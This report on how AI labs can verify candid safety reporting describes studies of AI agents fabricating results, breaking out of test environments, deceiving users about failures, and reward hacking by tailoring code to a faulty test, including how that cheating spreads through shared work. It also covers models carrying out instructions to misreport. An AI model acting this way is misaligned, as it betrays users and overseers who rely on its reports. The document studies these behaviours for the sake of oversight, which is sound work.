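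METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarizes an assessment for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The assessment found that agents were already doing significant engineering work at these companies. When progress was easy to verify, agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, but they did much worse when a task needed strategic judgment. Deciding whether three odd transcripts matter also takes judgment, and nobody can easily verify the answer.

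Agents also don't reliably admit when they couldn't do something. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 language models 200 tasks with obstacles such as broken tools. The agents typically guessed results, substituted other sources for the ones they couldn't reach, or fabricated files. Changing their instructions reduced this only a little. The researchers created the obstacles deliberately, so the results don't show how often agents do this in real research, though broken tools are common there.

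### METR's list of 44 incidents

METR published the full assessment, its Frontier Risk Report, in May 2026. It documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some agents fabricated results, and others broke out of test environments or tried to hide what they had done. METR concluded that agents facing hard tasks "routinely" took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to complete them. It knew of no agent outside artificial scenarios that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

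The 44 incidents can't be turned into a rate. METR took them from public documents, private reports by the companies and cheating in its own tests, so the count depends partly on how hard each company looked and how much it told METR. A company with many incidents on the list may just be more open, as may a hospital that reports many drug errors.

METR also found that the companies' monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behavior, though the systems varied in quality. It wants companies to log such incidents systematically, and it wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones.

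### Cheating that spreads through shared work

Agents in a team often read and build on one another's work, so one agent's cheating could influence the rest. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, using six commercial models. Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. Agents could respond honestly, by submitting correct code or reporting the faulty test, or cheat by tailoring their code to pass, which the instructions forbade.

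Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a file of everyone's earlier submissions, each labeled accepted or rejected by an automated system. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33% of the team agents cheated. The cause was a sentence in the team instructions saying that the system would accept code that passed the tests. When lone agents saw that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who didn't see it.

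Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The cheats in that experiment came from real teammates, so part of the gap could exist because some problems make everyone on a team more likely to cheat. Vaid ruled out that explanation in a later experiment by controlling how many accepted cheats each agent saw.

| Model | No accepted cheat in view | One | Three |
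|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. That doesn't make Anthropic's models safe in general, since Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

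Rejecting a cheat only weakly deterred other agents from copying it. Most agents still copied a cheat that the file labeled as rejected. Copying fell from 96% to 68% with an added line stating that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalized the cheater. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat also cheated.

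Vaid suggests that agents copy cheats because they may take acceptance as permission, and because the cheat shows them a method that passes the test. Rejecting a cheat removes the permission but leaves the method visible, so deleting rejected cheats from the shared file might work better than rejection alone. Nobody has tested that yet.

Warnings from honest agents helped if they came before the system accepted the cheat. After a chat message named the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one the system had already accepted. A lab that runs teams of agents should therefore withhold the "accepted" label until someone has checked the work by a method other than the visible tests.

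Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 7 points (39% compared with 32%).

The largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents, with one planted cheater in each. Every agent could see the latest code of six neighbors. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but stayed at 12% where planted honest agents posted warnings. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. That gap probably overstates the neighbors' influence if some networks had more tempting problems than others, because agents in those networks would be more likely both to cheat and to have cheating neighbors. The task clearly mattered, since none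 of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

Vaid's study does well on preregistration, but its sample of 20,111 agents is less varied than its size suggests. One model supplied 80% of the agents, and most conditions consisted of 14 problems run six times each. AI readers, not people, confirmed which submissions were cheats. Isler and Gächter's experiment with 815 people also controlled what participants saw of their peers. Vaid had about 25 times as many participants, but most were repeated runs of the same model.

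### Why agents aren't evidence about people

These results may seem to be a warning about employees. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) go further and present agents as a new way to test theories of how people learn to break rules, because a researcher can assign an agent's teammates at random, which rules out selection.

One study placed 1,260 agents, running on seven models, in teams with a scripted teammate and gave the agents coding tasks that they couldn't complete honestly. When the teammate said nothing, 62.9% of the agents cheated. The rate was 66.2% when the teammate announced that it had cheated and that everyone did, and 55.7% when it said that it had reported the problem.

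These effects are far smaller than the ones Vaid found, probably in part because the teammate's message came with no official acceptance and no code to copy. Many agents had also written their cheat before the teammate said anything. The effects are averages across models that differed widely. The two Claude models never cheated and GPT-5.6 Sol always did, whatever the teammate said. DeepSeek V4 Pro's cheating rate rose from 78.3% to 98.3% after the bad example and fell to 45.0% after the good one.

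Random assignment shows that the message changed what the agents did, but it can't show that people would react the same way. The agents had no job to lose and no history with their teammates, and Anthropic describes agents as "unlike people in many ways". The averages also depend on which models the researchers included. Replacing the two Claude models with two that behaved like DeepSeek would have made the average peer effect much larger. A lab shouldn't use any of these percentages to estimate how far dishonesty spreads among its staff.

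In the study, 13.7% of the agents that cheated described cheating as normal after the teammate had said so, compared with 3.4% when the teammate was silent. One told its user that it was following "the team's established practice". An engineer who sees a phrase like that in a report should find out whether any person established the practice. The Claude models told the user about the teammate's cheating in about 87% to 97% of their final reports, while the other models did so in 20% or fewer.

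### People who leave the cheating to a machine

Using an agent may also make the person in charge less honest. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied this with the die-roll task in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). In the first of their 13 experiments, 597 people either reported ten rolls themselves or had a machine report for them.

In a die-roll experiment, 95% of people who reported the results themselves were honest. That fell to about 75% when people had to tell a machine which number to report for each roll, about 50% when they chose example data to train it, and about 15% when they only had to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". Köbis and colleagues argue that vague controls let people get a false report without asking for one. A second experiment, in which people could choose whether to delegate, gave similar results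 among those who did.

The evidence is less alarming for instructions in ordinary language, which is how lab staff usually direct agents. When participants wrote out their instructions, about a quarter asked for some cheating. They requested no more cheating from machines than from people in the die-roll task, and only slightly more in a tax game.

Humans and AI models differed more in how often they obeyed instructions to cheat fully. Human helpers carried out only about 25% to 40% of these instructions, even though refusing cost them money. The AI models carried out about 60% in the tax game and 95% in the die-roll task. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages may be quite different for current ones. But the result suggests a risk to candor. A lead who wants a vague safety report normally needs an engineer to go along with it, and the engineer may refuse. An agent asked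 to write the same report may not.

Explicit prohibitions helped more than general reminders about fairness and integrity. The most effective one told the model, at the end of the user's instructions, that it was not permitted to misreport rolls under any circumstances. A lab could add "List every excluded run and the reason for excluding it" to each request for a report, though someone would have to write a suitable rule for each kind of task. Unlike a quiet word to a colleague, a request to an agent can leave a record, so the lab should also keep the instructions with the report. A reviewer could then see whether anyone had asked for a favorable summary.

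### AI analysis in the Hugging Face investigation

The outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident were open about how hard machine-written evidence is to check, which makes their work a good example of the problem. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and gave much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

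Some of the raw material was unreliable. The investigators estimated that agents had deliberately falsified entries in more than 7% of the transcripts, or over 90. Every case they found was a small test that was easy to spot. They looked for subtler falsification and found none, but couldn't rule out that some agents had edited or deleted records afterward.

The analysis had errors of its own. One agent missed a large amount of data while making an early chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators expected that other errors remained.

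The investigators also worried about bias, because GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, its summary did not make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second analysis agent review the case, it suggested that the first might have *overstated* the concern.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the incident. Wijk and colleagues noticed no specific lie in its analysis, but they weren't confident they would have detected one and couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them. OpenAI wrote that their assessment informed its own analysis, so an undetected error could also have affected the company's conclusions.

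None of this means they should have avoided AI. They judged that a careful human researcher would not have made most of the agents' errors, but that people couldn't have covered so much material in the time available.

A second agent is a weaker safeguard than it sounds because it may miss the same problems as the first. Two reviewers that each miss 20% of problems independently will together miss 4%, but two copies of one model that miss the same problems will still miss 20%. Anderson warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that misbehavior might be correlated across copies. A different company's model would probably be a better second reviewer, but someone still has to compare the report with the logs.

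### What the person who signs should check and state

CAISI, the US government center that tests AI models, used an AI tool to search its own evaluation logs for cheating, and people confirmed each case of successful cheating that it reported. This check catches false alarms but not cases the tool missed. People also need to read a random sample of the transcripts the tool didn't flag.

High overall accuracy doesn't show that an agent catches safety problems. If three of the engineer's 200 transcripts contain problems, an agent that labels all 200 normal is right 98.5% of the time but misses all three.

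The forum post *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* lists three kinds of false report that a signer can look for. The agent may state as certain something it couldn't verify, leave out errors it hit while working, or claim to have done work it didn't do. Comparing the report with the raw logs should reveal all three, provided the lab stores the logs where the agent can't change them.

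Suppose the agent does find the three transcripts and drafts the engineer's report. The engineer could check and label its claims like this:

| Claim in the draft | What the engineer checks | What the engineer writes |
|---|---|---|
| The model disabled its logging in three runs | Reads all three in the raw logs | "I confirmed this in the raw logs." |
| The other 197 runs were normal | Reads 50 of them, chosen at random | "An agent read all 197. I read 50 and found no further cases." |
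| A bug in the test setup was the cause | Looks for a test of this in the agent's logs and finds none | "This is the agent's explanation. Nobody has tested it." |

The second label should include its numbers, because a reader who knows the sample size can judge whether the check is good enough for the decision and can ask the engineer to read the rest. If the agent had missed ten cases among the 197, a random sample of 50 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. If it had missed only three, the chance would be about 59%.

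The report should also name the people responsible for it. The engineer is responsible for the checks they say they made, and whoever instructed the agent is responsible for the instructions. A manager who approves a launch based on a claim labeled "nobody has tested it" is responsible for that decision. The agent can't take any of this responsibility, because a lab has no meaningful way to hold it accountable.

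A lab shouldn't punish an engineer for an agent's error in a claim the engineer had labeled as unchecked, or staff will learn to leave the labels out. No experiment has tested labels like these, so the case for them rests on judgment. Their main advantage is that they make it harder for engineers to use an agent as an excuse. An engineer who never opened the transcripts can honestly say they didn't know what was in them, but they do know whether they opened them. Signing "I confirmed this in the raw logs" without having done so would be misreporting.

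## Testing whether internal reporting is candid

Checking whether a whole lab is candid is harder than checking one engineer's claim to have read the raw logs, because the most important evidence is what people never wrote down. The number of safety reports that staff file doesn't measure candor on its own, because it depends on both how many problems they notice and what share of those they report. The same is true of hospital error reports and company hotlines.

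Suppose staff notice 80 problems in a year and report 40 of them. If they file 60 reports the next year, they may have become more candid, or they may have noticed 120 problems and still reported half. If they file only 30, they may have become afraid, or they may have noticed just 40 problems and reported 75% of them.

To tell these explanations apart, a lab has to learn about problems from a source other than the reports. No AI lab is known to have published results from such a test, and much of the advice on running one therefore rests on judgment.

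### Following a finding up the hierarchy

The easiest test uses documents the lab already has. A reviewer picks an event, such as the three runs in which a model disabled its logging, and lists the facts an approver would need: what the model did, how often, what nobody yet understands, and when someone first saw it. The reviewer then looks for each fact in the engineer's notes, the manager's summary and the board's briefing. If the rate of three in 200 runs appears in the summary but not in the briefing, the lab can start by asking why it was left out.

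This method catches misreporting and withholding by anyone higher in the reporting chain than the person who wrote the first record, but not by an engineer who wrote nothing. Managers can evade it by briefing executives aloud or by putting bad news deep in an appendix. The reviewer should therefore ask approvers what they understood at the time, before showing them any documents. The reviewer should also choose events at random from the incident log so that management can't pick the flattering ones.

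The reviewer also has to be independent of the managers in the chain. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) argues that boards need objective information about high-stakes decisions and that internal auditors could supply it. It cites OpenAI's 2023 board crisis as a case where directors and executives had unequal information, but concedes that it's hard to know what auditors would have changed. Most labs have promised little internal auditing. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies and gave seven of them zero for internal audit.

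The same documents are dated, so the reviewer can also measure the time from first observation to decision. In the Hugging Face incident, roughly 40 days passed between the first known sighting of the agents' message board and the day OpenAI took the server offline. Cases with long delays deserve a closer look, although a delay doesn't prove that anyone withheld anything, since the report may have sat in a queue.

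A team can easily make its delays look shorter by starting the clock when it files the report instead of when someone first opened the transcript, or by quickly closing a case as "no action needed." Leaving out open cases also lowers the average. If a lab decides eight cases in three days each and two others are still open after 60 days, the average for closed cases is three days. A lab should start the clock at the first access recorded in its logs and publish the number of open cases next to the average. A fast response can still reflect poor judgment, as the on-call advice of June 27 showed.

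### Planting known faults

Neither comparison finds a problem that nobody recorded. A lab can address this by planting problems, as many companies do when they send staff fake phishing emails and count who reports them. A small group outside the team might change a number in an evaluation result or add a transcript in which a model appears to switch off its logging. The group keeps a sealed list of the planted problems and counts how many reach someone with the authority to stop the work.

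Suppose the group plants 20 faults in a year and staff report 14 of them. The estimated reporting rate is 70%, so if staff also filed 42 genuine reports, the lab probably had about 60 genuine problems (42 / 0.7). Because 20 faults is a small sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%, which would put the number of genuine problems between about 48 and 92. The calculation also assumes that planted faults are as easy to spot and as awkward to report as real ones.

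A missing report can mean that nobody noticed the fault, which isn't a failure of candor. To distinguish this from staying quiet about a known fault, the group should put some faults in material that a particular person has to read and sign. If the access log shows that an engineer spent ten minutes on a transcript, a missing report is more likely to reflect a lack of candor, though the engineer may still have judged the fault harmless. After revealing the fault, the group can ask the engineer why they didn't report it.

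A manager who gets hold of the list of planted faults can tip off the team, and staff who expect a test may report anything that looks artificial. A lab can also make itself look good by planting only obvious faults in quiet weeks. Faults planted shortly before a launch are a much better test, because staff then feel they have more to lose by reporting them. Someone senior then needs access to the sealed list, so that a report of a planted fault doesn't delay the launch or reach a regulator. The test will create the fear it is supposed to detect unless staff know that the program exists and nobody suffers for missing a fault.

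### Confidential interviews by outsiders

Planted faults can show that reports are getting lost but not why. An outsider who interviews staff in confidence can ask about spoken instructions, odd results that staff didn't think were worth an email, and what happened to the last person who complained. Interviews take more time, and the lab has to let the outsider talk to its employees alone.

Interviews work best when the interviewer picks people at random. If 10% of staff know of an unreported problem and all of them would be frank about it, 20 random interviews have about an 88% chance of including at least one person who reveals it. If only half of them would be frank, the chance is about 64%. A lab that chooses or approves the interviewees can reduce that chance to almost zero.

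*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) gives several reasons why staff might hold back even in private. They may benefit from a launch or worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement. The company also has a legal reason to prefer silence, because a review showing that it knew about a harm and did nothing could help prove negligence. The paper recommends that management explain exactly what employees may tell reviewers, and that interviews be credibly anonymous. Anonymity is difficult on a team of six, so an interviewer should talk to enough people that no finding can be traced to one person.

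Outsiders have collected lab employees' concerns this way before. Jeremie Harris, chief executive of Gladstone and a co-author of its report on AI risk, told TIME that the project had served as a "de-facto clearing house" for worried researchers at AI labs. The report protected its sources by quoting some of them without naming them or their employers. Like the employees who spoke to Axios, these researchers weren't a random sample.

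### Surveys in which a "yes" incriminates nobody

A survey can reach everyone, but an employee who fears retaliation has little reason to trust a promise of anonymity. Survey designers can offer better protection by adding random noise to the answers, so that a recorded "yes" doesn't prove that the person said yes. The question might be, "Do you know of a safety problem that nobody has reported to someone who could act on it?"

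The older version is randomized response, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965. Each person rolls a die in private. They answer "yes" regardless of the truth if they roll a one or a two, and answer honestly otherwise. Anyone who says yes can then attribute their answer to the roll.

The weakness of randomized response is that respondents can ignore the die. Someone with nothing to report who rolls a one is supposed to answer "yes," but may answer "no" because "yes" looks bad. If everyone did this, only people with something to report would say "yes," and the die would no longer protect them. *Secure Survey Design in Organizations* (Chassang and Zehnder, 2024) shows that in theory randomized response is no better than a direct question where people fear retaliation. It has done better than direct questions in some large one-off surveys, but employees who face the same survey every year have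 time to learn that a "yes" is risky.

In garbled reporting, which economists call hard garbling, software adds the noise rather than the respondents. It records every "yes" as a yes and changes a known share p of the "no" answers to "yes." Chassang and Zehnder found in laboratory experiments that this produced more truthful reports than asking directly. An earlier version of their paper (2019) concluded that the method should keep working after people have learned how everyone else responds.

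The lab can still recover the overall rate. Let t be the share of staff who answer "yes" and r the share whose recorded answer is "yes." The recorded yeses are the real ones plus a share p of the rest:

r = t + (1 − t) × p

Subtracting p from both sides gives r − p = t × (1 − p), so

t = (r − p) / (1 − p)

Suppose 400 staff respond, the software changes each "no" to a "yes" with probability p = 0.2, and 28% of the recorded answers are "yes." The estimated share who actually said yes is (0.28 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2), or 10%. That means 40 people said yes and 360 said no, and the software changed 72 of those 360 answers. Only 40 of the 112 recorded yeses, or 36%, are real, so a manager who stole the file and assumed that an employee with a recorded "yes" had said yes would probably be wrong.

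The noise makes the estimate less precise. The standard error, the typical size of a chance error, is

√(r × (1 − r) / n) / (1 − p) = √(0.28 × 0.72 / 400) / 0.8 = 2.8 percentage points

compared with 1.5 points for a direct question with the same true rate. The plausible range is therefore about 4.5% to 15.5%, instead of 7% to 13%. Raising p to 0.5 would protect people better, since only 18% of recorded yeses would be real, but the standard error would rise to 5 points.

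A lab can recover most of the lost precision by fixing the number of answers the software changes. Instead of giving each "no" a 20% chance of changing, the software picks exactly 80 of the 400 people in advance and records a yes for each of them, whatever they answer. This reduces the standard error to about 1.7 points. The survey application safely-report supports both methods. But fixing the number within small teams weakens the protection. If a team of five has one preset yes and the file shows two, someone on that team must have answered yes. A safety survey would be wiser to fix the number across the whole lab.

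Randomized response would fail badly in the same example. If half of the 72 people who were told to say yes but had nothing to report ignored the instruction, the file would contain 76 yeses, or 19%. The formula would then give a rate of about −1%.

Garbled reporting has weaknesses. Staff have to trust whoever runs the software, which receives their real answers, and AI engineers know how easily a server can store them. An outside organization should run it, publish the code and keep the list of preset answers away from the lab. Management can still game the survey by asking a narrow question or leaving out contractors, and staff who want to slow the lab down could answer "yes" falsely. The lab also can't investigate individual answers, because most of the yeses are noise. A garbled survey only estimates how many people know of an unreported problem, so the lab still needs a way for them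 to describe it.

### Harassment in Bangladeshi garment factories

Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, tested garbled reporting on real employees. They worked with a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh and surveyed 2,245 workers from two of its plants by phone, outside working hours. Callers asked whether the worker's line supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year. They randomly assigned workers to either direct questions or garbling, which set two of every ten answers to yes regardless of what the worker said. Callers explained the system and checked that workers understood it.

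| Behavior by supervisor | "Yes" to a direct question | Increase with garbled answers | Estimated rate from garbled answers | Rate the company's own channels would have shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 points (45%) | 13.5% | 3.7% |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 4.4 points (290%) | 5.7% | 1.0% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 4.8 points (271%) | 7.7% | 1.9% |

The estimates in the fourth column combine several groups, so they don't exactly equal the direct rate plus the increase. The increases in percentage points are a better guide than the percentage increases of 290% and 271%, which start from about six and seven people in a group of roughly 400. Even the percentage-point increases have wide margins of error, and the one for physical harassment could plausibly be anything from 2 to 7 points.

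The last column is the most useful for a lab. Boudreau and colleagues calculated it from what workers said about whether they had complained internally. For each kind of harassment, the company's channels would have shown between a sixth and just over a quarter of the rate estimated from the garbled survey. An AI lab could make much the same comparison between its own reporting channels and a garbled survey.

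The study passes most of the checks that the older dishonesty experiments fail. The researchers preregistered it and randomized workers individually. They dropped 101 interviews by a caller who hadn't followed the procedure and one with a worker under 18, leaving 2,143 people in the analysis. They also tested two ways the result could be misleading. If confused workers were saying yes by mistake, counting all of them as "no" should have removed the effect, but the increases were still between 3.6 and 3.8 points. If the explanation had just made workers trust the callers more, they should also have admitted more when callers asked everyone directly about another sensitive subject, supervisors obstructing requests for leave, but they didn't.

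Two gentler methods had no clear effect. In one, callers spent extra time chatting about family and hobbies. In the other, the survey left out the worker's team and supervisor. Most companies call a survey anonymous when it leaves out names, so a lab shouldn't assume that this kind of anonymity is enough. Recording team names alongside the garbled answers also showed that victims were isolated. In teams with at least one victim of sexual harassment, the chance of a second was only 8%. A company that waited for two complaints before investigating would have missed most cases, and a lab with the same rule could easily miss a problem reported by the only engineer who had read a transcript.

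No one has yet published a replication of the method at another employer. *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale*, a registered follow-up at several Bangladeshi factories, is designed to compare higher and lower garbling rates.

It is also unclear how much of this carries over to AI safety. A worker whose supervisor hit them knows what happened, whereas the engineer with three odd transcripts may not know whether they matter. Garbling reduces the fear of exposure but does nothing about doubt. A lab could use that limitation to test what keeps people quiet, by asking half its staff directly and half with garbled answers. A large difference between the two groups would suggest fear. If there is little difference, the lab should look harder at doubt, loyalty and the belief that nothing will change.

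### What one lab could detect in a year

A lab that surveys its staff in January and again in December will want to know whether candor has improved. Statistical power is the chance that a study detects a change that really happened. By the usual standard, which is 80% power with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the smallest change a lab can reliably detect is

2.8 × √2 × standard error of one survey

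The √2 is there because both surveys contain chance error. The figures in the table apply when 10% of staff know of an unreported problem and everyone answers.

| Type of survey | One lab, 400 safety staff | Five labs, 2,000 safety staff |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 5.9 points | 2.7 points |
| Garbled, each "no" changed by chance | 11.1 points | 5.0 points |
| Garbled, number of preset answers fixed | 6.6 points | 3.0 points |

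If the share of staff at a single lab who knew of an unreported problem fell from 10% to zero, the simplest garbled survey would still fail to distinguish the drop from chance about a quarter of the time. Fixing the number of preset answers helps a lot, but the share would still have to fall by about two-thirds for the survey to detect the change reliably. If only 63% of staff took part, as in Bangladesh, every figure in the table would be about a quarter larger.

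The direct question looks best in the table only because the calculation ignores people who lie. If half of those who know of a problem answer "no," a direct survey will give a fairly precise estimate of 5% when the true figure is 10%. Worse, if it later becomes safer to speak up at the lab, more people will admit what they know and the problem will appear to grow.

Testing for fear by asking half of a lab's 400 staff directly and garbling the other half's answers has even less power. The lab could detect a difference of about 9 points, twice what Boudreau and colleagues found in factories. Five labs together could detect a difference of about 4 points, just enough to detect an effect as large as the one in the factories. Tests with planted faults have less power still. With 20 faults a year, a lab could detect only a change of roughly 40 points or more in the share that staff report. Five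 labs with 100 faults between them could detect a change of about 18 points.

Pooling is therefore worthwhile, but an average across five labs shows whether the industry is changing, not which lab got better or worse, and one large lab can dominate it. Pooling is more useful for testing a remedy. If five labs each randomly gave half their teams a new reporting procedure, 100 teams in each group could reveal an effect as small as about 0.4 standard deviations, compared with 0.9 for one lab with 20 teams in each. Pooling also has a limit. Karl Koch of AIWI guessed in 2025 that only a few thousand people in the world are in a position to see the most serious risks, so 2,000 safety staff may already be a large share of them.

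### Existing surveys of AI lab employees

Existing surveys are far less rigorous than this. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a podcast interview from August 2025, Koch described interim results from AIWI's survey of people at the leading AI companies. Of the respondents, 55% didn't know about the whistleblowing policy their company says it has. Roughly half had low confidence in their ability to judge risks. More than 90% couldn't name an organization that supports whistleblowers, and all of them doubted that government would understand or act on a concern.

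Koch gave no sample size with these figures. If ten people answered and all ten doubted the government, the true share among lab staff could still be as low as about 70%. AIWI recruited people through its own network and a public call, so respondents probably cared more about whistleblowing than their colleagues did. The 55% is more striking as a result, since less interested staff are even less likely to have read the policy. But the distrust finding is less reliable, because people who already distrust official channels have more reason to answer such a survey. AIWI also campaigns for labs to publish their policies, and a finding of poor awareness supports that campaign.

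AIWI has since developed a survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. Any employee of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI or xAI can take part. The core questions take five minutes and cover awareness, barriers to speaking up and how people evaluate concerns. Every question is optional. To keep out impostors, AIWI uses trivia that only insiders should know and looks for contradictory answers. AIWI won't compare companies, so staff have one less reason to flatter or punish their employer, but the results won't show which lab is worst.

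The survey page also shows how hard it is to earn trust. AIWI promises "no metadata collection" but says further down that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. This may have an innocent explanation, such as a distinction between personal data and timing data, but a nervous engineer could abandon the survey at that point. AIWI's promised report should state how many people from each company answered and how AIWI reached them.

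Other work is less directly about the labs. Researchers at the University of Manchester reported that AI engineers recognize ethical risks but that workplace culture keeps them from acting, and they plan to test this in a larger, broader survey of engineers.

### What outsiders can check without access

Outsiders such as regulators, journalists and customers can compare a company's blog post, its technical report and its former employees' testimony about the same event, and note which facts are missing from each. This comparison makes the June 27 alert stand out in OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident. Outsiders can also measure how long a company took to disclose an event if it publishes the date when staff first saw the problem.

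Outsiders can also compare versions of a company's safety framework. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened without clear justification, and that without a log of changes, outsiders struggle to tell whether a company has sensibly updated a commitment or backed away from it. They also warn that a company's documents may not match its practice.

Resignations and open letters, such as the July letter that Fortune (2026) connects to growing alarm inside the labs, show that some people are willing to speak up, but they provide little information about everyone else.

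Published data on internal reporting would help more. *Call on AI Companies*, AIWI's 2025 appeal, asked labs to publish how many reports they receive and resolve, how many complaints of retaliation follow, how satisfied the people who reported were, and how well staff know and trust the system. None of the major labs published such data at the time. One employee told AIWI that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire" about the company's procedures, so low use of a channel could mean that staff are uncomfortable asking where it is.

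Even these figures describe only people who came forward. An outsider who can get one more disclosure from a lab should ask how many faults it planted in the past year and how many of them were reported to someone who could stop the work. The lab should also say who chose the faults and who kept the list, because a lab that tests itself with easy faults can report almost any score it likes.
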